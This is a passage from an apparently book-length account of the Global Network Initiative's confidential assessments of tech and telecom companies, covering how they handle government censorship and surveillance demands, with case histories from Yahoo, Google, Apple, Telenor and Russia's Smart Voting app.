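4. The company and the assessor agree on the final selection. If they drop a case that the outsiders wanted, the assessor has to explain why.

The company must agree to the list of cases, so it can keep an embarrassing one off, but the outsiders will know that it did. They seem to have real influence, since 68 of the 88 cases in 2021/2022 were chosen in response to their suggestions.

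Eight cases cannot show how often a company follows its own rules when it receives thousands of demands a year. The Global Network Initiative describes the cases as illustrations rather than a statistical sample, and adds that the assessment "does not judge how a company handled any individual case". A company could therefore handle one demand very badly and still get a good result if its procedures were sound and it was improving them.

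### What the company can hold back

The company may write the first draft of most of the assessment report, including the case studies. The assessor drafts the parts on access to information, concerns and recommendations, and must verify what the company wrote. The company reviews the text twice before it goes to GNI, to correct mistakes and remove confidential material.

The Global Network Initiative's rules let a company withhold information that the law forbids it to disclose. A company can also withhold information to protect its users' privacy, its contracts, its competitive position or attorney-client privilege, which keeps a lawyer's advice to a client secret. Privilege can cover a lot because a company's lawyers usually handle government demands, and their advice on whether to fight an order is often the most revealing document in the file. The Global Network Initiative's *Public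 report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that assertions of privilege limited what assessors saw in the first cycle. American secrecy law also prevented assessors from examining national security orders.

The company must tell the assessor as precisely as it can what it is holding back. The assessor must then state whether it saw enough to do the assessment and identify any gap that affected its work. This rule is useful, but the public does not see the assessor's statement because it goes into the confidential report.

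GNI's reviewers get three weeks to read the report on a secure website and cannot download or print it. They then meet with each company's staff and the assessor for at least an hour. The assessor cannot reveal anything the company removed. Still, a campaigner who knows a country well can ask an executive directly what happened there, and few people outside GNI get that chance.

### The vote on "good faith"

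The reviewers have to decide whether the company is making a "good faith effort" to put the principles into practice and whether it is improving. The Global Network Initiative prefers this to a rating, which it thinks would soon be out of date as technology and law change. But a member with excellent procedures gets the same finding as one that started badly and has improved a little, so the finding doesn't show which is better. Arthur D. Little sorted the Sullivan signatories into three categories, so investors could at least see which companies were ahead.

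In the current cycle a task force votes first and the board makes the final decision. If the task force does not reach consensus, a finding needs two-thirds of all its votes and at least half the votes in each of GNI's four groups. The company under review does not vote. The Global Network Initiative gives an example with twelve voters:

| Group | Voters | Votes needed from the group |
|---|---|---|
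| Companies | 6 | 3 |
| Campaign groups | 3 | 2 |
| Academics | 2 | 1 |
| Investors | 1 | 1 |
| Whole task force | 12 | 8 |

Six companies cannot clear a fellow member alone. Two campaign groups can block a favourable finding, and so can the single investor. But the form seems to require the same majority for an unfavourable finding, so at least three companies would have to vote that another company had failed. They may hesitate to do so because that company will one day vote on them.

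If an assessor reports a compliance problem, the company has to write a plan to correct it, with a timetable and a way to measure success. The board can also put a company under special review for 120 days, and can extend the review. As a last resort, it can end the company's membership. A company that lost its membership would suffer some embarrassment and lose GNI's advice, but it would keep its customers and licences.

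### The results of each cycle

| Cycle | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013/2014 | Google, Microsoft, Yahoo | All three compliant with the principles |
| 2015/2016 | The same three, Facebook and LinkedIn | All five making good-faith efforts |
| 2018/2019 | Eleven, including phone companies for the first time | All eleven making good-faith efforts |
| 2021/2022 | BT, Ericsson, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nokia, Orange, Telenor, Telia, Vodafone, Yahoo | All eleven making good-faith efforts |
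| 2024 to 2026 | Fifteen due, six reported so far | Strengths and recommendations published for the six |

In the first cycle, the assessors reviewed only the founding companies. The January 2014 report noted that, as far as GNI knew, no organisation had reviewed such cases before. The third cycle added the phone companies that had joined GNI in 2017. They can face harder demands than websites do, because a government can order them to cut off a whole region. One of them was Vodafone, whose *Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessment* dates the company's first favourable finding to March 2019 and its second to 2022.

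The fourth cycle, covering October 2019 to October 2021, is the best documented. Assessors held 114 interviews, about ten per company, and read thousands of pages of documents, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). They examined 88 cases, eight per company. BT and Ericsson were the only newcomers. All 22 board members, ten of them from companies, could take part in the review.

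All thirty findings were favourable. This might be because GNI's members take the code seriously, which is plausible, since companies that do not care about it have no reason to join. The standard might also be too easy to meet. Outsiders cannot tell from the findings alone, because GNI does not publish the votes or the assessors' reports.

Telenor's case shows how little the finding can tell outsiders. The fourth cycle covered the first eight months after Myanmar's military coup of February 2021, and the board found that Telenor was making good-faith efforts. Ndiwalana's *Telcos hang up on multistakeholder accountability to facilitate government demands* reports that in 2026, facing legal action in Norway, Telenor admitted that it had given the junta call logs and location data of suspected opponents after the coup. Board members may have discussed Myanmar at length in private, but the public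 finding gave Telenor's customers there no warning.

### What the published findings contain

GNI publishes a summary for each company and, separately, some of the case studies. It released the fourth cycle's cases in February 2024. *GNI Releases Case Studies from the Fourth Assessment Cycle* (2024) warns that the published set leaves out many of the most sensitive cases and that GNI removed sensitive details from the rest. The full version of a case names the agency that made the demand and usually the country. It also records whether officials followed their own law and how the company responded, with the assessor's comments. Most published cases are anonymous, so readers can learn what kinds of incidents occur but usually can't check an account against press reports or a user's own experience.

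The summaries name the companies but describe few events. On 11 November 2026, Anjum (2026), in *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report*, described the findings on the first six companies of the fifth cycle. Three were new to assessment:

- **Zoom** has a systematic way of handling government requests. The reviewers recommended that it set up a human rights team under a senior manager.
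- **MTN**, an African phone company, has a "Digital Human Rights Playbook" for its staff. The reviewers recommended a simpler version, adapted to local conditions, for regional employees who are not experts.
- **The Wikimedia Foundation**, which runs Wikipedia, leaves most decisions about content to volunteers. The reviewers recommended written procedures so that it responds consistently to demands from different governments.

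These recommendations are more informative than the verdict. The recommendation to MTN suggests that employees in the countries where demands arrive may have struggled to use the company's own rules. The recommendation to Wikimedia implies that similar demands could get different answers depending on who received them. But readers do not learn about any particular demand to MTN, whether the company obeyed it, or what happened to the customer.

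The other three companies, Verizon, Google and Meta, received credit mostly for how they organise the work. Verizon requires a human rights lawyer to review high-risk demands from abroad. Google has placed its human rights council inside a more senior compliance body, and Meta has a formal process for raising problems with its chief executive. Such arrangements make it harder for a junior employee to hand over a dissident's emails unnoticed, as Yahoo's Beijing staff did in 2004, but they do not reveal what the chief executive decides.

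### Changes for the fifth cycle

GNI had 22 members when it began and more than 100 by early 2025, but until the fifth assessment cycle only the board could judge companies. Aung (2025) explains in *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* that GNI now draws each task force from its accountability committee. Any member that completes training and accepts the confidentiality rules can join the committee. This brings in people with knowledge of more countries and technologies.

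GNI also stopped assessing every company at once. In the fourth cycle, eleven reports reached the board within a few months. The new schedule put first-time assessments in late 2024 and split the other companies between the two halves of 2025. The schedule has slipped. Nine companies were due a decision by the end of 2025 on Aung's timetable, but only six received one. Assessments of Microsoft, Nokia and others moved into 2026, and GNI will report on those in 2027, according to Anjum (2026), in *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report*.

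The staggered schedule left gaps in the record. For previously assessed companies, the last cycle ended in October 2021 and the new reporting periods start in April or October 2022. Assessors can take cases from the months between only by exception. For all these companies, the gap includes Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when several governments were making urgent demands about news and propaganda.

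The public also waits a long time for results. The review of Zoom, MTN and Wikimedia covered events up to June 2024, and GNI published the findings in November 2026.

Another change lets a company bring a current problem to the committee as a "tabletop exercise" and get advice in time to act on it. The company can later submit the same problem as one of its eight cases. This is probably the most practical help GNI offers, and it partly makes up for the slowness of the formal review. However, some reviewers may end up judging how a company handled a case they had advised it on.

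Assessors can now reuse work that companies do for regulators. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to study the risks their services create, and independent auditors check some of that work. Google told its assessor that it had built the Act's requirements into risk procedures that GNI's principles had already shaped. Reusing the work saves money, but a check designed for a European regulator may barely cover secret demands from a European government.

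### What the new assessments cover on AI

AI features come into an assessment through the process review, which covers how a company studies the risks of new products. Anjum reports that the 2025 assessments covered both companies' checks on their own AI and their responses to government interventions in AI. Zoom, for instance, carries out privacy impact assessments of its AI features. Aung's *Addressing New Trends in Platform Governance and Information Integrity in GNI Assessments* lists laws that make companies filter content automatically among the demands expected to appear in the new case studies.

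These are mostly the older questions about users' speech and data, applied to new software. They do not cover whether a company should sell a model to an army, though GNI's rules for equipment makers come close. Nokia and Ericsson sell network equipment and rarely receive orders about individual users, so GNI encourages them to submit cases about how they vet customers, especially governments, before a sale. An assessor could similarly ask an AI lab who checked a buyer, what they found, and whether anyone ever turned down a sale because of it. The fifteen companies due for assessment in this cycle include Google, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

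### The 2016 resignation

The Electronic Frontier Foundation left GNI in 2013 over the secret orders that companies could not discuss. New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights, led by Michael Posner and Sarah Labowitz, criticised GNI and resigned in 2016. Posner had helped found the initiative.

The centre complained that GNI's members had no shared view of what the organisation was for. GNI asks the same people, in the same meeting, to advise a company on difficult demands and to hold it to its promises. These roles conflict, because the company needs to trust its advisers with its mistakes, while campaigners need to be able to act on those mistakes.

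The centre also thought that GNI was retreating from judging whether companies complied with the code. The wording of the findings supports this. In 2014 the board called three companies compliant, while later boards found only that companies were making good-faith efforts. The current toolkit advises companies announcing their results to avoid terms like "compliance" or "pass". However, GNI's governing documents still use the word "compliance" freely and still let the board discipline a company that falls short.

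The third complaint was about GNI's small budget. It was running on well under one million dollars a year, while some of its members were among the richest companies in the world. A small budget makes GNI depend on assessors whom the companies pay, and leaves it few staff to check their work. Even in the current cycle, one manager reads every assessor's report and collects the reviewers' questions, and a law firm working for free checks the reports for antitrust problems.

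### The case for confidentiality

GNI defends its secrecy on two grounds. The first is that companies will be franker with campaigners and investors if what they say stays confidential. The second is that publication could destroy a company's means of resisting state demands. GNI says on its *Assessment Reports* page that it combines cases or removes names to protect members' ability to push back.

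The second argument is strong in some cases. Suppose a phone company receives an order to cut off a city on the eve of an election. Its lawyers notice that the law requires a minister's signature, ask for it, and gain two days in which people can still send messages. If GNI published this, the next order would arrive already signed, and the local manager might be in danger. Secrecy also helps companies comply with antitrust law, which restricts what the competitors on GNI's board may tell each other.

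Neither argument justifies keeping everything secret. GNI could publish how many reviewers voted against each finding, how many of the 88 cases ended with the company complying in full, or each assessor's statement on whether the company had withheld too much. None of these would show a government how to write a better order. At present, the board and the company agree on what the public will learn, and non-public information about a company can be published only with that company's permission. By contrast, Arthur D. Little published each company's grade but kept secret how it had reached the grade.

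### Scoring companies from public evidence

MacKinnon later founded Ranking Digital Rights, which compares companies using only what they publish. It doesn't need their consent, so it can score firms that would never join GNI. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* of its 2025 results for large technology companies covers three Chinese firms and names Alibaba among those that made notable progress. Anyone can check the published scores against the companies' own documents.

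In 2026 the project scored twelve phone companies. All of them published something about how they handle network shutdown orders, but only MTN, Telefónica and Telenor disclosed how many they had received. None reported any censorship demands received through informal channels. Ndiwalana concludes that large phone companies describe their procedures much more readily than the demands they receive. América Móvil scored best for explaining how it handles government demands but published no count of censorship requests. GNI's findings have a similar weakness, since they cover procedures far more than outcomes.

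A high score can also mislead. MTN came second overall, though its reports leave out surveillance demands at its Iranian affiliate. MTN argues that it cannot influence management there because it owns only 49 per cent. Yahoo made a similar argument about Alibaba. In the Republic of the Congo, a presidential security agency used MTN's official messaging service to ask people for information about suspected gang members, yet MTN got a near-perfect score for explaining how it handles demands for user data. Ranking Digital Rights can find such an omission when journalists or local groups have exposed it, but it cannot ask to see the company's files. GNI assessors can ask to see them, but usually cannot tell the public what they contain.

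The two methods would work best on the same company, because public scores show what it has failed to publish and confidential reviewers can ask why. But fewer phone companies now undergo both. In 2022 four of the companies in the index belonged to GNI: MTN, Orange, Telenor and Vodafone. By 2026 only Orange and Telenor were still members. Vodafone had received two favourable findings before it left, and MTN had completed its first assessment only the year before.

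## 2013 to 2016: Secret surveillance orders from the companies' own government

GNI's assessors may ask for a company's files, but an American company could break the law by showing them a secret surveillance order. The public had little idea how much this secrecy kept out of the assessments until June 2013, when the Guardian and the Washington Post began publishing documents from Edward Snowden. He was a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government.

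### PRISM and gag orders

The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA had collected emails, photos and other data from internet companies since 2008. *FOIA Cases*, a page by the American privacy group EPIC, lists nine services: Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, Apple, AOL, Skype, YouTube and PalTalk. Six of them belonged to GNI members, since Microsoft owned Skype and Google owned YouTube. In 2011 PRISM supplied 91 per cent of the roughly 250 million internet communications that the NSA acquired each year under its main legal power to spy on foreigners abroad. The first reports said the agency was tapping "directly" into the companies' servers, but the companies denied giving any government unfettered access.

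Most of these demands rely on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and a secret tribunal, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, oversees them. The FBI can also send a national security letter, which demands customer records without a judge's approval. Both usually come with a gag order, which forbids the company to tell the user or anyone else about the demand. Gag orders are also common in ordinary police work. Facebook's *Global Government Requests Report* (2016) says about 60 per cent of American requests for its users' data included a gag order.

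Companies under a gag order could not tell GNI's assessors about the demands it covered, even though GNI promised confidentiality. US law prohibited companies from disclosing "any information related to" US national security requests, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Report Finds Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo Compliant with Free Expression* (2014). In the first cycle, the assessors therefore studied demands from many governments, but not the secret demands from the US government.

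### The Electronic Frontier Foundation resigns

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had helped draft the code, resigned from GNI on 10 October 2013. In its letter, EFF described GNI's most important work as an "honest audit" of member companies, which required them to be frank with campaigners in private. Gag orders made this impossible. EFF no longer believed that audits, "no matter how independent", would find the weaknesses that governments secretly introduced into companies' products. It did not accuse the companies of bad faith, and it accepted that many people in the industry disliked the government's interference.

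This objection is stronger than the usual complaint that companies pay their own assessors. If a company hides something, an assessor can compare documents or question other employees, but that does not work when everyone who knows the answer would break the law by giving it. An assessor looking into an AI lab's classified contracts would face the same problem.

EFF also had its own reputation to consider. Until the United States seriously reformed its surveillance programmes, EFF would not sign joint statements by GNI members that relied on what the companies said about the security of their products. It added in its press release that it could no longer vouch for the credibility of the assessments. It still credited GNI with making companies more aware of the risks of censorship and surveillance.

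Computerworld's *NSA surveillance revelations prompt EFF resignation from Global Network Initiative* quotes GNI's response that the secret orders made its work "more important than ever". A month earlier, GNI had asked 21 governments, including those of the United States and Britain, to report on their surveillance requests and let companies do the same. The request was reasonable but did not address EFF's point about what an audit could find under the existing law.

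Human Rights Watch, which stayed in GNI, wanted assessors to examine what they could see: whether a company fought excessive secrecy and overbroad requests, protected its users by technical means, and lobbied for better surveillance laws. Human Rights First (2014), which also stayed, pointed out that GNI's founders had been thinking of repressive governments with weak courts. It said that companies in the United States could resist without endangering their staff or their licences, so they had "wide latitude" and should use it.

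Human Rights Watch's tests are useful because outsiders can see evidence of a company's lobbying and encryption. But a company could pass them all and still obey a sweeping secret order, as Yahoo did in 2015. EFF was right about the limits of an audit, though its departure from GNI did not ease the gag orders.

### Suing to publish the numbers

Google had been publishing counts of ordinary government requests for several years, but could not include orders under FISA. On 11 June 2013, days after the first Snowden stories, it asked the government for permission to publish totals for these orders, and a week later it petitioned the surveillance court. Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn filed similar motions, and Apple filed a supporting brief, according to an EFF timeline. The companies had both commercial and principled reasons to sue, because customers had read that the NSA had unrestricted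 access to the companies' servers.

They settled on 27 January 2014. In a letter to the five companies, Cole (2014), the Deputy Attorney General, set out two ways to report:

- A company could give separate figures for FISA orders and national security letters, in bands of 1,000.
- It could instead combine all national security demands into one figure, in bands of 250 that began with 0–249. It could report the number of "customer selectors" targeted, such as email addresses, in the same way.

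Under the second option, an email provider that receives three national security demands in six months and one that receives 240 both report 0–249. A provider that receives none cannot say so. Companies also had to wait two years before they could report a new kind of order, according to Techyes.

The five companies published their first figures a week later. They had won the right to show roughly how many demands they received, but readers still could not learn what the government sought in any of them. The companies had dropped their suits without a ruling on whether they had a constitutional right to publish exact numbers.

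The government soon used its settlement with the five companies to limit what other companies could disclose, including Twitter, which had never agreed to it. In April 2014 Twitter gave the government a draft report on the national security requests it had received. Five months later, officials replied that the information was classified because it did not fit the framework in Cole's letter, according to the complaint Twitter then filed in court.

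Reporting improved a little after that. By April 2016 a change in the law had allowed Facebook to report in bands of 500 instead of 1,000. *Reflecting on Google's GNI Engagement* (Segall and Walden, 2016) explained that in December 2016 Google published national security letters whose gag orders had been lifted through lawsuits or new legislation. Readers can learn more about what the FBI asks for from the text of one letter than from any band of numbers.

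### The reform coalition and encryption

At the end of October 2013, six of the companies, including Global Network Initiative (GNI) members Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, also wrote jointly to Senate leaders to ask for more transparency and better oversight. GNI welcomed the letter in *GNI Applauds Tech Company Letter on Surveillance Reforms* (2013), but wanted the reforms to protect people outside the United States too.

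In December the four GNI members launched a campaign called Reform Government Surveillance with AOL, Apple, LinkedIn and Twitter. Hickok, of the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, lists its five principles: limits on governments' authority to collect users' data, oversight, transparency about demands, the free flow of information, and avoiding conflicts between governments' laws. All five are reforms for governments to make, and none commits a company to refuse anything, so a member could obey a secret order without breaking them.

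The campaign could claim some success in 2015, when Congress passed the USA Freedom Act. Yahoo later called the Act's reforms "hard-fought" and singled out the addition of a "special advocate" to the surveillance court, where judges had often heard only the government's side. The companies' share of the credit is hard to measure because Snowden's disclosures had changed the politics of surveillance.

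In February 2014 the Global Network Initiative (GNI) said it was "deeply alarmed" by reports that the British agency GCHQ had intercepted millions of Yahoo users' webcam images, according to its *Privacy & Surveillance* page. Companies could encrypt the traffic between their users and their servers without permission from Congress, and an agency tapping a cable could then no longer read it. But a company can often still read the data on its servers, so the agency can order the company to hand it over. Encryption still gives users some protection, because the company learns of the demand and can contest it.

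But Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's chief lawyer, told Reuters that companies that could encrypt everything had an "added responsibility to do some of the work" that intelligence agencies used to do. If a company designs its product so that even the company cannot read the data, the government may have to ask it to change the product.

### Yahoo's secret court case, 2007 to 2008

Yahoo had fought a secret order before it joined GNI. In 2007 the government issued directives under the new Protect America Act, requiring Yahoo to help monitor customers whom officials believed to be outside the United States. The government did not need a warrant for each target. Yahoo refused, arguing that the directives violated its customers' constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, and the government asked the surveillance court to make it comply.

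The government first argued that Yahoo had no right to bring a case on its users' behalf. The court rejected that argument but ruled on 25 April 2008 that the directives were lawful. ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014), an account by Yahoo's lawyers, describes how they worked "in secret" and were initially warned that they might have to wait 25 years to tell anyone. According to more of their account, quoted in Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA*, they had to wait four days to read the ruling and were not allowed to take notes when they did. On 5 May they received a copy, along with a demand that Yahoo say the same day whether it would comply.

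The government then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. Four weeks at that rate would have cost Yahoo about $26 million, and the next four about $420 million. The court refused to suspend its order during an appeal, so Yahoo began to comply under threat of contempt, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. It lost the appeal on 22 August. The *Statement by the U.S. Department of Justice* says the appeal judges thought foreign intelligence was a special need that justified an exception to the warrant requirement, and that the government had enough safeguards to make the searches reasonable.

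Yahoo's lawyers had not seen all the evidence against them, because the government gave the judges some documents in secret. These included an earlier ruling on the government's surveillance procedures that Yahoo might have used to challenge those procedures. The ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*, citing the Washington Post, reports that after the government won, it got the court's permission to show papers from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to comply. Yahoo's defeat therefore weakened the position of other companies, which had played no part in the case and could not have helped Yahoo.

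GNI published its code two months after Yahoo lost the appeal, so the code cannot be why Yahoo fought. Yahoo had spent the previous two years negotiating with human rights groups about how companies should handle government demands, but it could not tell them it was contesting one. Given the threatened fine, Human Rights First's phrase "wide latitude" seems somewhat generous. Yahoo's managers could safely go to court in the United States, but the company could not afford to keep refusing after it lost.

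### Yahoo scans its customers' email, 2015

In October 2016, the Reuters article *Yahoo Secretly Scanned Customer Emails for U.S. Intelligence* (Menn, 2016) reported that Yahoo had built a program to search all incoming email to its hundreds of millions of Yahoo Mail accounts for a set of characters supplied by intelligence officials. Chief executive Marissa Mayer and other managers had decided to obey the government's order partly because they expected to lose in court. They asked the email engineers to write the program without telling the security team, which discovered it in May 2015 and at first thought hackers had broken in.

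Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned. He told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored messages. Menn's sources were three former employees and a fourth person, all unnamed. Yahoo called the story "misleading" and said the scanning described "does not exist on our systems", which did not rule out that it had existed in 2015.

Federal officials later said the surveillance court had ordered the search and that the characters were linked to a terrorist group backed by a foreign government, according to Reuters' *This Civil Liberties Group Is Urging Verizon to Fix Yahoo User Protection* (2016). Sources told Reuters the order relied on a part of FISA that requires a finding that a particular "facility" will probably carry a target's messages. A facility usually meant one phone number or email account. More than 30 advocacy groups protested that nobody had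 publicly treated an entire email service as a facility, Reuters' *Why a Secret Court Order to Yahoo Will Likely Remain Hidden* (2016) reported. Some specialists thought Yahoo could have challenged the order's breadth or the demand to write new software, but others thought the court could lawfully order a search for a term instead of an account.

Under GNI's code, Yahoo was supposed to interpret demands narrowly, but it could consider its chance of winning when choosing which ones to contest. Its senior managers expected to lose a challenge to this order, as Yahoo had lost in 2008. Yahoo may therefore have complied with the code even while searching every customer's email. Human Rights Watch (2016), a GNI member, found the conduct hard to reconcile with Yahoo's own promise to fight any request it considered "unclear, improper, overbroad, or unlawful". Human Rights Watch had the better case,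 because an order to an email company can hardly be broader than one covering every account, and Yahoo could have objected in a US court.

The published statistics would have revealed almost nothing, because a single order to search for one set of characters would probably have counted as one demand, and perhaps one selector, however many people's email Yahoo scanned. In July 2016, three months before the story broke, the Global Network Initiative (2016) announced that its assessment had found Yahoo compliant. It also noted that the law still limited what companies could disclose about national security requests, so readers could not take the finding as evidence of how Yahoo handled secret orders.

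As in the Polaroid case, the public learned what had happened from employees. Yahoo then asked the Director of National Intelligence to confirm whether the order existed and declassify it. In its letter, Yahoo (2016) complained that American law would "severely punish" companies for speaking about such orders. Officials briefed some congressional staff but did not expect to release the order.

Google said it had never received a request like the one Yahoo received and would answer "No way" if it did. Microsoft said it had never secretly scanned email in this way, but would not say whether anyone had asked it to.

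### Apple and the FBI, 2016

In February 2016, a federal judge ordered Apple, which had never joined GNI, to write software that would help the FBI get into an encrypted iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting of December 2015. Apple refused and contested the order in open court. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Yahoo joined Amazon and other technology companies in a brief supporting Apple.

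These companies competed with Apple, and some were GNI members, but they did not need a shared code to support Apple. The order was public, so they knew about it, and a ruling against Apple could have forced them to weaken their own products. None of them could win the FBI's business by giving in, because the FBI wanted Apple to alter Apple's software. Yahoo's rivals had much the same interest in its 2008 case, but they could not support its challenge because they did not know about it.

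The FBI unlocked the phone with a third party's help and dropped the case, so no court decided whether the government could make Apple write the software. It is also unknown whether the support of Apple's competitors would have made a difference.

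## 2017 to 2024: Threats to staff, a secret search project and exits from countries

In the San Bernardino case, Apple could refuse the FBI and argue in open court without putting any employee in danger. In Russia and Myanmar, refusing the government could put a company's employees in danger. Google, a founder of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), also caused trouble for the group by secretly preparing to resume censoring search results in China.

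### Google's Dragonfly project

Google had stopped censoring its Chinese search engine in 2010. In early 2017 it began building a new one, code-named Dragonfly, which would hide pages about dissidents, democracy and peaceful protest and return nothing for blacklisted queries. The Intercept revealed the project on 1 August 2018, using confidential documents. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff two weeks later that it was "exploratory", but The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had already built the infrastructure. In July the head of search had told the team to have the product ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed".

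GNI's principles had allowed Google's earlier censored search engine, so they probably did not prohibit taking part in such broad censorship, although The Intercept thought they appeared to. The project conflicted more clearly with Google's commitment, as a GNI member, to study the human rights risks before entering a country. The Intercept later reported, according to a list of documents kept by Human Rights in China, that Google had shut its privacy and security teams out of the project. If so, the employees best placed to judge the risks to users had little say in it.

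Members of GNI's board questioned Google about Dragonfly in a conference call. According to The Intercept's sources, the Google officials were not forthcoming, which angered people within GNI. GNI's confidentiality was meant to encourage frankness, but it did not do so in this case.

Three groups with seats on the board, including Human Rights Watch, then joined eleven others in an open letter asking Google to cancel the project. Amnesty International (2018) published the letter, which cited GNI's principles in a footnote. Google replied in October that it had not committed to building the search engine. WITNESS (2018), a group that trains people to film human rights abuses, complained that the reply did not explain how such a product could fit Google's promises on free expression. Google employees published their own letter against Dragonfly in November.

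In July 2019 a senior Google executive said the company had "terminated" the project. Amnesty International's *Google must fully commit to never censor search in China* (2019) gave much of the credit to hundreds of employees and more than 70 outside groups. Amnesty had run its own campaign, so it had an interest in crediting public pressure. Google also needed Beijing's approval, and the trade war between the United States and China had slowed talks about it. Still, the campaigns against Dragonfly were possible only because insiders had leaked it. Even after ending the project, Google refused to rule out similar work in China.

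No public sanction followed. Google remained a GNI member and received a favourable finding in the 2018/2019 assessments.

### The Hong Kong pause, 2020

A national security law that China imposed on Hong Kong took effect at the start of July 2020. Within days, police arrested a man for brandishing a Hong Kong independence flag. Google stopped handing over user data in response to new requests as soon as the law took effect, according to Bloomberg's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft Pause Hong Kong Data Requests*. Telegram, a messaging app popular with protesters, was the first company to announce such a policy. Global Voices' *Tech giants halt data requests* (2020) lists Facebook, WhatsApp, Google, Twitter, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Zoom as following after the authorities published enforcement rules on 6 July.

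Apple did not join them. McGregor (2020) reported in *How Hong Kong's new security law is already throttling its open Internet* that the company was still "assessing" the law and would wait for guidance from the US government. The Chinese-owned video app TikTok decided to leave Hong Kong.

GNI's code calls for companies to read each demand narrowly. It did not require them to pause all responses to one government, as these companies did. GNI membership also does not explain which companies took part, since Google, Facebook and Microsoft were members but Twitter and Telegram were not.

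As in Apple's dispute with the FBI, the demand was public and no company could gain by complying while the others refused, because police who want a Facebook user's messages cannot get them from Google.

The commitment was also limited. Facebook told Hong Kong Free Press (2020) that it was pausing "pending further assessment", including "formal human rights due diligence", and Google and Twitter spoke only of the immediate future. None of the three named a demand it would always refuse. Their announcements are good evidence that competitors can refuse together for a week, but weak evidence of how these companies treated later requests.

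### Russia and the Smart Voting app, 2021

Supporters of Alexei Navalny, the jailed Russian opposition leader, ran a project called Smart Voting that told voters which candidate was most likely to beat the ruling party's. Before the parliamentary election of September 2021, they distributed its recommendations through an app.

On 19 August the Russian internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, ordered Apple and Google to disable the app because of its links to Navalny's outlawed foundation, according to Meduza (2021), an independent Russian news site. Both companies left it up for four weeks. On 16 September the regulator threatened them with fines, and their representatives attended a parliamentary commission meeting. The representatives could not explain at the meeting what their companies intended to do, according to a regulator cited in Interfax's *Smart Voting app removed from Google Play and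 App Store* (2021). The next morning, as voting began, Apple and Google removed the app from their Russian stores.

Fines were probably not the deciding factor in Apple and Google's removal of the opposition voting app. Meduza relayed a New York Times report that officials had threatened Google employees in Russia by name. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, cited AFP news agency sources who described threats of serious criminal charges and arrests. All these sources were anonymous, but their accounts agree and fit the timing. *Apple and Google's removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire* (Meyer, 2021) quotes a Navalny aide who said the companies had "caved into the Kremlin's blackmail". The Kremlin called the removal "compliance with legal requirements".

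Google was a GNI member and Apple was not, yet both removed the app on the same day. Google followed the code by limiting the removal to Russia. But Access Now's *Not good enough* reports that both companies declined to issue official statements, so Google appears to have neglected its duty to tell users why the app was gone, perhaps to protect its staff. GNI filed no posts under Russia between November 2016 and March 2022, which suggests that it made no public statement about the app.

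PEN America's *Russia Effectively Blackmailed Apple, Google Into Removing Voting App* calls this approach a "hostage model". Some governments make it easier by requiring foreign internet companies to open a local office or name a resident representative. Russia passed such a law in July 2021, two months before the election. These laws have a legitimate purpose, because regulators and customers need someone to sue, but they also put local staff and representatives within reach of the police. If a company has no staff in a country, the government can impose a fine, which may be hard to collect, or block the service, which annoys its own citizens. If the company has an employee there, officials can threaten that person with prison, and the company may have only hours to decide whether to comply.

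A shared code gives little protection against such a threat. Apple and Google together ran the app stores on nearly all smartphones, so Russia had no other company to turn to, but it could still arrest employees of both. A company can avoid the danger by having no staff in the country, but local-office laws are meant to prevent that.

In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Global Network Initiative warned that sanctions and public campaigns were pressing companies to withdraw services that kept Russians connected to the outside world. Companies that stayed available continued to receive orders. Google complied with 54 per cent of Russian removal requests in 2023, according to the Russian rights group OVD-Info, which could not tell how many were political. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that Apple removed an app run by RFE/RL from its Russian store in October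 2024. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, blocked Russians' access to tools for evading censorship, citing the risk to its community and staff, but restored access after public criticism.

### Why phone companies have less room to refuse

An internet company can serve a country from servers and offices abroad, but a phone company needs a licence, radio frequencies, towers and engineers in the country. The government can take away the licence or seize the equipment. The phone company's records of who called whom, and from where, are often stored in the country too.

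Telenor, Vodafone and Orange joined GNI in 2017, nine years after its launch. They accepted the same principles as Google but had fewer ways to uphold them under pressure.

### Telenor in Myanmar

Telenor, majority-owned by the Norwegian state, built a mobile network in Myanmar that served about 18 million people. The fullest account of its departure is the Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025). A national contact point is an office that hears complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies and can make recommendations but cannot impose penalties.

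Myanmar's authorities wanted Telenor to provide *lawful intercept*, equipment that lets officials listen to calls and read messages as they happen, and stored records about particular customers. Telenor bought an intercept system in November 2017, according to the campaign group Justice For Myanmar, and got it "ready for use" but said it never switched it on. Telenor received 70 requests for customer records in 2019, 97 in 2020 and 153 in 2021.

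After the army seized power on 1 February 2021, Telenor called live interception a "red line" and did not allow it before leaving the country. In September 2021 Telenor (2021) said that activating interception was "unacceptable" and that the conflict between local law and human rights made it impossible to stay. But it met every request for stored data after the coup. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that these requests covered about 1,300 customers.

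Telenor's manual required staff to escalate such requests to senior managers, up to and including the chief executive, if they were unusual or dangerous. Press reports cited by the contact point indicate that top managers knew of the risks in individual cases and complied anyway. Escalation does little for customers if the company has already decided that it cannot refuse.

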